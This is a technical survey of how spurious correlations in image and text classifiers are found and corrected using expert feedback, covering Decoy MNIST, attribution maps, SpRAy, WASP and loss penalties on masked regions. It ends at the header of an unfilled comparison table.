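# Correcting image and text models with expert knowledge: editing explanations and removing spurious correlations

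## Spurious correlations, explanations and the correction loop

A model trained on labelled examples learns whatever patterns help predict the label. Ordinary training cannot separate patterns that belong to the thing being classified from those that come from how the data were gathered. For example, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such failures, describes image classifiers that were trained to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays but relied on metal tokens that appear in the images and differ between hospitals, instead of signs of the disease. A radiologist who knew that a diagnosis depended on a metal token would reject it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to show domain experts what a model depends on and to use the experts' objections to change the model.

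### Decoy MNIST

MNIST is a widely used collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) turned it into a test case called Decoy MNIST by adding a grey patch, 4 pixels by 4, to a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, a digit $y$ gets a patch of shade $255 - 25y$, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), so the shade reveals the digit. For example, a 0 always comes with a white patch and a 7 with a dark grey one (80). In the test images, the shade is random.

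Their small network had two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. On plain MNIST it scored 98% on the training images and 96% on the test images. On Decoy MNIST it scored 99.6% in training and 55% at test. Guessing would give about 10%, so the network had clearly learned something about pen strokes as well, but not enough to classify digits reliably when the patch was misleading. For example, it classified one test image of a 7 as a 3 because of the patch.

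How far the score falls depends on the network and the training set-up. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise, and its uncorrected model reached 99.9% in training and 78.9% at test, compared with 98.8% at test without the patches. A corrected score on this dataset is therefore hard to interpret without the uncorrected score it started from.

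### Spurious features, core features and groups

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not where the model will be used. The patch is the spurious feature, called a "confounder" or "shortcut" in some papers. The strokes are the core feature because they determine the label and still do so when conditions change. Many papers also use the term "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.

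Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the example of sorting photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. The water behind a bird is spurious if the aim is to classify the bird by its own characteristics. If the aim is to classify by habitat, the water is relevant and the bird's plumage is spurious. The paper also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds being on water, from those that sampling creates, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. More careful data collection would remove the signature but not the water.

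Formal definitions of a spurious correlation differ. Jiang and colleagues require that the attribute be non-predictive of the label and that it occur with more than one label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that the strength of a correlation should not determine whether it is spurious, since even a perfect correlation can be. In Decoy MNIST's training set, for example, the shade of the patch always identifies the digit. Strength still matters in practice, because a training set with a few waterbirds on land contains some evidence against relying on the background. Decoy MNIST's training set contains no evidence against relying on the patch, so that information has to come from outside.

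When a dataset contains exceptions to a spurious correlation, researchers can count them by group. A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by combining bird photographs with separate backgrounds. They measured average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA (celebrity faces) and MultiNLI (sentence pairs).

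| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Smallest training group | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 56 waterbirds on land, of 4,795 images | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | blond or dark hair | gender | 1,387 blond men, of 162,770 images | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | entailment, contradiction or neither | negation words | 1,521 entailments with a negation, of 206,175 pairs | 82.5% | 65.7% |

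These models classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in their worst group. They had fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that worked on new ones, so checking training accuracy for each group would not have revealed the problem either.

Waterbirds remains a standard benchmark, and scores on it have risen substantially. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% for group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues that trains on the worst group's loss instead of the average loss. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that the benchmark mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds, so differences of a point or two between methods are somewhat suspect.

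### Why ordinary validation data hide the fault

Developers normally hold back part of their data and test the model on it. If the held-back part comes from the same source as the training data, it contains the same spurious correlation, and a model that exploits the correlation scores well. For example, a model tested on a held-back tenth of Decoy MNIST's training images would score close to its training score. In Waterbirds, the correlation has exceptions, such as waterbirds on land. These make up 1.2% of the training images, so on data with the same mix a model could misclassify all of them and lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy.

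Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, documented this in a dataset that had not been altered to produce the problem. They trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in 20 Newsgroups, an old collection of internet discussions. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts but 57.3% on web pages they collected separately about the same subjects (819 for each). The classifier used words such as "Posting", which comes from the message headers and occurs in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. After manually removing such words, they trained a second classifier, which scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so a developer relying on validation accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

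Validation data can expose a model's reliance on a spurious correlation if they are designed for it. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its matching background, land or water, while the validation and test sets split each kind evenly between the two, as *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes. But only someone who already suspects the background can build such a set, and explanations are one way to arouse that suspicion.

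### What an expert may be shown

Experts may see any of five kinds of explanation. The first three below produce attribution maps, which score each pixel, region or word by its influence on the prediction.

An input gradient is the derivative of the model's score for a class with respect to each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed all the derivatives in one backward pass through the network and plotted their magnitudes as a map, in which bright pixels are those where a small change would change the score a lot. The method is fast. On Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues needed 0.000045 seconds per explanation. But the gradients can be close to zero when the model is far from changing its answer.

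Grad-CAM works further inside a convolutional network, the type of image model that passes small filters across a picture and records where each one responds. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the grids of responses $A^k$ from the last convolutional layer, weight each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, add them up and keep the positive part:

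$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $y^c$ is the score for class $c$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. The result is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells in some common networks, which developers enlarge to cover the image. Much of the literature treats it as an estimate of the network's attention map.

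LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no access to the inside of the model. It hides random subsets of the words or image regions, records the model's output each time, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants closer to the original. The weights of that linear model are the explanation. LIME is much slower than computing a gradient (1.54 seconds per image in the Decoy MNIST comparison), and it misses some faults. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no choice of regions can explain.

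A counterfactual image is a version of the original changed just enough to change the model's prediction. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, add noise to an image and then remove it step by step with a diffusion model (an image generator trained to undo noise). During this process, gradients from the classifier push the picture towards the other class, and a second term keeps it close to the original. The expert then compares the two pictures. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) used a related method and found that adding features of flowers, rather than of the insect, raised several classifiers' confidence in "bee". Diffusion takes a lot of computation, which newer work tries to reduce. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, replace diffusion with flow matching, which learns a direct path from the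 source image to the target class.

A concept score measures how much a concept the expert has chosen in advance, such as stripes, matters to a class such as "zebra". In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collect images that show the concept and random images that do not, then train a linear classifier to separate the network's internal activations for the two sets. They use the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary to represent the concept. The score is the share of zebra images whose "zebra" output rises when the activations move slightly in that direction. Since any random set of images also yields a direction, they repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and discard concepts whose scores are inconsistent.

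Attribution maps show which part of the input was important but not why, as Beckh, Müller and colleagues (2021) note in *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge*. If a map highlights a corner of a Decoy MNIST image, an expert correcting the model can see that the patch there matters but still has to work out that its shade encodes the digit.

### From highlighted phrases to a loop

The idea of giving a learning system reasons as well as labels predates most of these explanation methods. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had an annotator highlight the phrases that made a film review positive or negative. They deleted a highlighted phrase from a review to make a contrast document, and trained the classifier to be less confident about the contrast document than about the original. With their largest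 training set, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. They wanted to get more out of each labelled example, not to find spurious features, and the annotator received no explanations from the classifier.

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) followed a 2010 proposal to let users correct a system through its explanations. Its prototype sorted messages into folders such as hockey and baseball, showed the words behind each decision, and let the user adjust how much a word counted. Participants understood the system 52% better than those with a conventional one and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. The prototype used naive Bayes, which is simple enough to show users nearly everything that went into a prediction. A neural network's predictions can't be laid out this way, and in 2017 Ross and colleagues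 instead added a penalty to training for explanations the expert objected to. Teso and Kersting's 2019 paper, "Explanatory interactive machine learning", gave a name to correcting models through their explanations.

Friedrich and colleagues describe the resulting procedure as a four-step loop that starts from a model trained on the examples annotated so far.

1. **Select.** Choose an example that still lacks a label or a checked explanation, at random, by hand, or by a rule such as the model's uncertainty.
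2. **Explain.** Present the model's prediction together with an explanation of it.
3. **Obtain.** Collect the person's correction of the label, the explanation or both. For an image this is often a mask, a marking of the pixels that should or should not matter.
4. **Revise.** Add the correction to the annotated examples and retrain, then go back to the first step until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

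Without the second step, this is active learning, an older technique in which a person labels examples that the model selects. Correcting a label helps only when the model's answer was wrong. The uncorrected network is right on 99.6% of Decoy MNIST's training images, so a person who saw only its answers would have almost nothing to correct. Selecting the images it is least certain about may not help much either, since a network that can use the patch is likely to be confident on images that contain it.

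The person can mark what is irrelevant or what is relevant. Friedrich and colleagues think that it is usually easier to know what is irrelevant, and that rewarding a model for using the right region does not guarantee that it stops using the wrong one.

A developer can revise a model through its loss, attention map, internal representation or training data. For Decoy MNIST, an expert could mask the corners of the images, and the developer could add a penalty to the loss for sensitivity to those pixels. The expert could instead draw an attention map concentrated on the digit, and the developer could train the network to match it. The developer could also look for the direction in the network's activations that represents the grey patch, as when computing a concept score, and suppress it. To change the data, the developer could add copies of the images with patches of other shades or, where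 a dataset has exceptions to the spurious correlation, give the rarer groups more weight.

Which of these options works depends on whether an expert can outline the spurious feature. A mask suits Decoy MNIST because the patch sits on pixels that anyone can outline, and Friedrich and colleagues chose their image benchmarks for that property. A sepia tint covers the whole picture, so an expert would have to name it as a concept or supply pictures without it.

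## Finding what a model wrongly relies on

An expert has to find a spurious feature before correcting the model's reliance on it. Ross and colleagues planted the patch in Decoy MNIST themselves, but ordinary datasets don't come with a list of spurious features. Experts usually start looking for them in the model's explanations.

### Reading attribution maps one at a time

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise small patches of an image statistically. Both had excellent test accuracy on horses.

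They explained both with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's output score and passes it back through the layers. Each neuron $j$ distributes its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons $i$ that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Unlike input gradients, the pixel scores add up to the output, so each is a share of the prediction.

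The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag naming the photograph's source. To check whether the classifier relied on the tag, the researchers cut it out of the pictures. This considerably weakened the classifier's "horse" decision and hardly affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

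Inspecting maps this way only works if the expert opens pictures that contain the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that a model's maps can look sound on images that lack it. An expert who opened ten random horse pictures would have about an 11% chance of seeing no tag, and about a 90% chance of missing a feature that appears in 1% of the pictures.

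### Clustering the maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore also introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps for a whole class so that a person only has to look at a few groups.

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of interest.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar the maps are to each other, and cluster them. A common measure for maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is $s_{ij} = \exp(-\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, set to zero for maps that are not near neighbours. Spectral clustering puts these similarities in a matrix $S$, forms $L = I - D^{-1}S$ (where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each map's total similarity to the others), and uses the eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues as new coordinates for the maps.
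4. Look for a large jump between successive eigenvalues. If the maps fell into four completely unconnected groups, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero, so the position of the jump suggests how many clusters there are. A person then inspects each cluster.

On the horse pictures, SpRAy found four clusters: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a source tag in portrait-format pictures, and a source tag in landscape-format ones. It also revealed that the neural network, which had seemed to be the sound model, recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added at the borders to make pictures square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and changing it strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand, so it is good evidence that clustering can reveal a feature nobody suspected.

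*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting the new coordinates in two dimensions so that an expert can see the clusters.

SpRAy compares maps pixel by pixel, so its clusters depend heavily on where a feature appears. That is probably why the source tag ended up in two clusters. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) shows that SpRAy can group maps by where a feature is instead of what it is, and notes that averaging the maps would blur out a watermark whose position varies between images. SpRAy should work better for artefacts that stay in one place, such as dark corners in skin-lesion photographs. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) avoids the problem by averaging the scores within meaningful segments of each image, wherever they appear, but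 this requires a segmentation method that picks out the feature.

Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to assign images to groups when exceptions to the spurious correlation were very rare. SpRAy performed poorly with this imbalance and with complex features.

### Models trained without labels

Many image classifiers now start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned general-purpose representations without class labels. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that such models can have spurious correlations even without labels to correlate with. Their paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

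One COVID-19 classifier was trained on representations from PubMedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with captions. The X-rays came from a large older collection without COVID-19 cases and a small GitHub collection with both positive and negative cases. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. It classified every image from the older collection correctly but wrongly flagged 40% of the healthy GitHub cases as COVID-19, though the test set had only 25 of these.

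To find the cause, the researchers used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that shows which pairs of regions make two images similar in the model's representation. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, the matching regions were text-like annotations. CLIP, the general-purpose model that PubMedCLIP derives from, also relied on text. When the researchers added a logo to every picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while that of an ordinary supervised model fell only from 83.8% to 83.2%. Removing the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text restored accuracy on the logo pictures to 85.0%, which supports the conclusion that CLIP's reliance on text caused the drop.

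Other models relied on the people in pictures. A fish classifier built on Barlow Twins, which learns by matching two altered crops of the same picture, fell from 83.1% to 75.6% on a rebalanced set of pictures that all contained humans. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to the cropping, because a person in the middle of a picture is enough to match the crops, so training does little to make the model represent the fish. If they are right, cleaning the data would not fully solve the problem.

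They also tested detectors that flag defective products by comparing them with images of intact ones. One detector relied on very fine detail across the whole image. When they switched to a resizing method that smooths the image, the share of defects this detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported such faults in this type of model.

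### Deleting tokens

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, typically 196 for a 224-by-224-pixel image, and processes each as a token. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) delete one token at a time and measure its influence as the drop in the model's confidence in the correct class, $\zeta_k = \hat{y} - \hat{y}_{-k}$, where $\hat{y}$ is the original confidence and $\hat{y}_{-k}$ is the confidence without token $k$.

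Deleting a patch has an advantage over covering it up. A convolutional network needs something in place of the missing pixels, and it may react to the filler. For example, a ResNet-50 classified a partly masked image of a panda as a soccer ball, while vision transformers that skipped the masked tokens still classified it correctly.

The method then compares the most influential token outside a human-drawn box around the object with the most influential one inside it:

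$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k \,\in\, \text{outside}} \zeta_k}{\max_{k \,\in\, \text{inside}} \zeta_k}$$

A value above 1 means that the strongest single piece of evidence lies outside the box. Kang and colleagues computed this value on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, for three models with the same architecture. On the 26,317 images that all three classified correctly, the mean was 0.64 for a model trained with labels, and 0.35 (DINO) and 0.68 (MAE) for two models first trained without labels. On 12,458 images that at least one model got wrong, the means were 0.94, 0.83 and 0.84, in the same order. Training first without labels can therefore lower or raise the value, depending on the method.

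Some high-scoring images had watermarks, and in sports pictures the models often relied on the people. Other high scores only reflected a problem with the boxes. "Space bar" was among the worst classes for all three models, but ImageNet's pictures of space bars are nearly identical to its pictures of typewriter keyboards, so the rest of the keyboard affects the answer. Kang and colleagues did not validate the index against known spurious correlations. The index is best used to rank images for expert review, as in their mammogram case study, where high scores picked out images in which the model relied on chest fat outside the breast area.

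### Comparing a classifier's weights with words

Experts who use token influence or attribution maps have to name the feature themselves. *WASP* (Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues, 2024) gets names directly by comparing a classifier's weights with words. It can do this because it uses CLIP, which represents images and phrases in the same space.

They start each class's weight vector at CLIP's representation of the class name, then train the weights on the dataset. During training, the vector drifts towards whatever else helps predict the class. To see where it has gone, they collect phrases from automatically generated captions, remove those related to any class, and score the rest. For class $k$ with weights $w_k$, and a phrase $c$ that CLIP represents as $M(c)$, the score is

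$$s_{k,c} = w_k^{\top} M(c) - \min_{k'} w_{k'}^{\top} M(c)$$

A high score means the phrase fits class $k$ much better than it fits some other class. For Waterbirds, the phrases included "forest" and "bamboo" for landbirds and "lake" and "boat" for waterbirds.

WASP doesn't need any exceptions to the spurious correlation, unlike methods that look for patterns in a model's errors. To test this, the researchers removed all the exceptions from three training sets and penalised the classifier for linking WASP's phrases to particular classes. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% to 57.9% on Waterbirds, from 18.6% to 31.3% on CivilComments, a set of online comments, and by less than one point on CelebA. When they instead penalised random phrases unrelated to the classes, it reached 46.6% on Waterbirds and 19.1% on CivilComments.

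On ImageNet, WASP linked "firemen" to the class "fire truck". In a test on 1,000 generated pictures of a peafowl alone and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, all checked by hand, the CLIP-based classifier recognised every peafowl in the first set but only 5.3% in the second, where it answered "fire truck" 93.4% of the time. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 30.1% of the birds in the second set, so the fault is not limited to CLIP. However, WASP can only find things in its list of phrases, and a caption is unlikely to mention a faint scanner artefact.

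When a developer does have labelled images in which the correlation fails, the model's errors are useful evidence. *RAVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues) groups similar image regions and looks for groups that tend to be present when the model makes mistakes. In tests on 654 models with known spurious correlations, precision among its ten top-ranked results averaged 61.8%, compared with 21.2% for the best competing approach, random selection. On the 168 models with the strongest reliance, RAVL reached 91.1% and the best competitor 42.0%.

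### Can explanations reveal a feature nobody suspects?

In most demonstrations of these methods, the researchers know which spurious correlation they are looking for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests what happens when the user doesn't know.

Researchers planted a signal in a single class of a training set, using either a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. The researchers called a model "spurious" if adding the signal to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal. They then compared explanations from the two kinds of model, scoring the similarity of attribution maps from roughly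 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

When the image contained the tag and the model relied on it, the maps mostly highlighted the tag. On the bone-age task, their similarity to an ideal map was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the attribution method. But maps from the normal model, which did not use the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61, so an expert could easily have concluded that this model relied on the tag too. All the attribution methods did poorly on the blur. Concept scores gave fewer false alarms. They detected the tag and the stripes, but only when the researchers tested for those concepts specifically, and they missed the blur even when the researchers tested for it.

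To test the case where the signal is unknown, the researchers used images that did not contain it. Three of the four attribution methods gave only weakly similar maps for the two bone-age models (similarity of 0.35 to 0.39), so the signal did have some effect on the maps. But someone with a single model has no other maps to compare, and a difference between maps does not show that the signal is a tag.

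They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been warned about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
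|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the spurious model. Attribution maps lowered its rating by a point among people who hadn't been warned, but only to the middle of the scale. The study didn't test domain experts on material from their own field, and a radiologist may be quicker to object to a highlighted hospital tag.

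*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious correlations, and proposed a measure for comparing all types of explanation. As in the work of Adebayo and colleagues, the method compares models that have learned a spurious correlation with models that have not. This shows whether the explanations contain evidence of the correlation, but not whether a person would notice it.

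A more practical answer is to search many images and name what turns up. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five spurious correlations in sound recordings, four of which the models learned. Its automated search described three of the four clearly, described the other, wind, as a continuous sound, and raised no false alarms. The aeroplane padding is also a counterexample to a strong version of the objection, although SpRAy had access to images containing the padding, whereas the test for unknown signals used only images without the signal. The objection still holds for an expert who browses a few maps, and for features as inconspicuous as background blur.

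### What attribution maps cannot show

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) notes that a saliency map explaining why a picture might show a husky can look essentially the same as one explaining why the same picture might show a flute. Four kinds of spurious feature are particularly easy to miss.

- **Size.** A model that classifies an object by how large it appears may highlight the object, just like a model that uses its shape.
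- **Position.** A highlighted object may matter because of what it is or because of where it is. The expert would have to move it to find out.
- **Colour balance.** As with the sepia-toned photographs, there is no region to pick out. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a user study, recommends supplementing maps with measures of overall contrast or brightness. Delzer and Bender suggest clustering maps from deeper layers, where a model may represent overlapping features such as texture and tint separately.
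- **Absence.** If a missing tag counts as evidence against "horse", the map has nothing to highlight except perhaps the empty corner.

A spurious feature can also be spread so thinly over many regions of an image that it can't be seen. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) found signs of this in chest X-rays, though it could not rule out other explanations.

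### Which method to try

**If the expert suspects a feature,** the best test is to add it to images that lack it, remove it from images that have it, and count how many predictions change. This works for size, position and tint as well as for tags. If the feature is hard to edit, the expert can compute a concept score for it. Adebayo and colleagues advise using attribution maps only on images that contain the suspected feature, and only for the class it goes with. Because these maps can give false alarms, a highlighted tag does not prove that the model relies on it.

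**If the feature is unknown,** the choice depends on what the developer has:

- With labelled data from another source, start with the errors, as RAVL does.
- With only the original data, run SpRAy if artefacts are likely to stay in one place.
- If the feature is probably something a caption would mention, and the classifier uses a model like CLIP, try WASP.
- For a vision transformer and images with boxes around the objects, rank the images by token influence.
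- If a tint or a difference in size seems possible, generate counterfactual images, which can show such changes directly.

The expert can then test each suspected feature by editing. If the search finds nothing, the model may still rely on something it shouldn't. In Adebayo and colleagues' tests, attribution maps and concept scores performed poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew it was there.

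## Penalising reliance on regions the expert marks as irrelevant

Once an expert has marked a spurious feature with a mask, a developer can retrain the model with a loss that penalises reliance on the masked region. Ross and colleagues introduced the standard version of this penalty in the paper that presented Decoy MNIST, and most later methods replace one part of it.

### The loss, term by term

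A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly it does on the training examples. Ross and colleagues add up three terms:

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \lambda_1 \underbrace{\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \lambda_2 \underbrace{\sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{weight decay}}$$

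Here $n$ runs over the examples, $d$ over the pixels and $k$ over the classes.

- **Right answers** is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the term is small when the predicted probability $\hat y_{nk}$ of the correct class is close to 1.
- **Right reasons** is the new term. The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 where the expert has marked a pixel as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The derivative is an input gradient, taken here of the log-probabilities summed over all classes. An example without a mask adds nothing to this term.
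- **Weight decay** is a common way to discourage large weights $\theta_i$. It doesn't use the mask.

A small example shows what the second term does. Take a logistic model, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to get a logit, and converts the logit to a probability $p$. For the input (1, 1), the weights (1, 3) and (4, 0) both give a logit of 4. Both models therefore give the correct class a probability of 98.2%, and both have a cross-entropy of about 0.018, so on this example the first term cannot tell them apart. Now suppose the expert masks the second input. With two classes, the derivative of the summed log-probabilities is $(1-2p)$ times the input's weight $w_2$, so the first model's penalty is

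$$\big((1-2p)\,w_2\big)^2 = (-0.964 \times 3)^2 \approx 8.4$$

The second model's penalty is 0, because its output doesn't depend on the masked input. Weight decay alone would favour the wrong model here, since $1^2 + 3^2 = 10$ is less than $4^2 = 16$.

Using the gradient of the probability instead of the log-probability would give the first model a penalty of only 0.003, because a confident model's probability hardly changes when an input changes. Ross and colleagues found that log-probabilities worked best in practice.

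They also considered rewarding large gradients in relevant regions, but decided against it because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be, and even a good model can have small gradients on relevant pixels when it is far from changing its answer. They chose to penalise reliance on the masked pixels rather than delete them because an expert's mask may be imprecise.

### Setting the strength of the penalty

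Developers usually choose a setting such as $\lambda_1$ by trying several values and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy. That doesn't work if the validation data contain the same spurious correlation. Ross and colleagues instead recommend increasing $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size at the start of training. In their tests, this range also gave the highest test accuracy, and setting $\lambda_1$ wrong by a factor of ten made little difference. If $\lambda_1$ is far too large, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and the model does no better than guessing.

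The rule gave a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments, but the right value depends on the explanation and the network. Friedrich and colleagues used values from 0.1 to 1,000,000 when they compared correction methods. They chose these values by test accuracy, which a developer without clean test data could not do, so their results are probably somewhat optimistic.

### How many masks it takes

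With every patch masked, Ross and colleagues' network improved from 55% accuracy on Decoy MNIST to about 96%, the level it reached on ordinary MNIST. Weight decay was the same with and without the masks, so it cannot explain the improvement.

To find out how many masks are necessary, they made a dataset of 5×5-pixel colour images that a network can classify by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners match and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ. In the other class, neither is true. Without masks, the network always learned the corner rule. Masking the corners made it switch to the top-row rule, but this took about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the dataset. When every training batch included masked examples, 50 masks (0.2%) were enough. A developer with few masks should therefore include some in every batch.

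When training data were scarce, correcting the model by masking the corners lowered its accuracy. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn, since three pixels can differ in 24 ways while the corners can match in only four. A corrected model may need more examples than the faulty one did.

If no expert has drawn a mask, a developer can generate one automatically. Ross and colleagues train a model, mask the pixels with the largest gradients, train a second model that avoids them, and repeat. An expert then chooses among the models. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition recovered the accuracy on ordinary MNIST, but some later models relied on the patch again.

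### Penalising other kinds of explanation

The same mask works with any explanation that a developer can differentiate during training. Schramowski and colleagues proposed using Grad-CAM in 2020. Their penalty scales the Grad-CAM map to a fixed range and squares its values inside the mask. It takes little compute but only works for convolutional networks, and the map is so coarse that one cell may cover both a patch and part of the object.

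In 2021, Shao and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how altering a training example would change the trained model. Their penalty multiplies this estimate by the input gradient and squares the result. It is slow to compute because it requires second derivatives.

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, introduced contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP). Contextual decomposition follows a chosen group of pixels through the network and splits each layer's output into a part due to the group and a remainder. At the end, the logits are the sum of the group's contribution $\beta(x)$ and everything else, $\gamma(x)$. In the logistic example, the second input contributes 3 of the logit of 4 in the first model and nothing in the second. The expert sets a target $t$ for each group $S$, which is zero for an irrelevant patch, and the loss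 penalises the distance from it:

$$\lambda \sum_i \sum_S \lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - t_{i,S} \rVert_1$$

The network computes $\beta$ while making a prediction, so training doesn't require the gradient of a gradient. Penalties on input gradients require this second derivative and more than double the memory that training needs.

CDEP can also reduce reliance on some features that an expert cannot outline. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit in MNIST its own colour, then inverted the colours in the test set. A mask would not have helped, because the colour covers the digit itself. Since a single pixel carries colour but not shape, they penalised the contributions of individual pixels. This raised test accuracy from 0.2% to only 31.0%, while the penalty of Ross and colleagues left it at 0.2%. CDEP also works on text. When "he" and "she" indicated the label in a set of film reviews, it raised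 accuracy on test sentences with those words from 64.2% to 78.0%.

### Six methods compared

Friedrich and colleagues compared the four penalties with HINT, which rewards a model for using the right region, and with counterexamples, which are edited copies of the training images. They used three datasets: Decoy MNIST, the same patches on pictures of clothing (Decoy Fashion-MNIST), and photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC 2019 collection, where coloured patches lie next to some benign lesions. Their skin-lesion test set excluded images with patches. The table gives average test accuracy over five runs and the training time on Decoy MNIST.

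| Method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | Skin lesions | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
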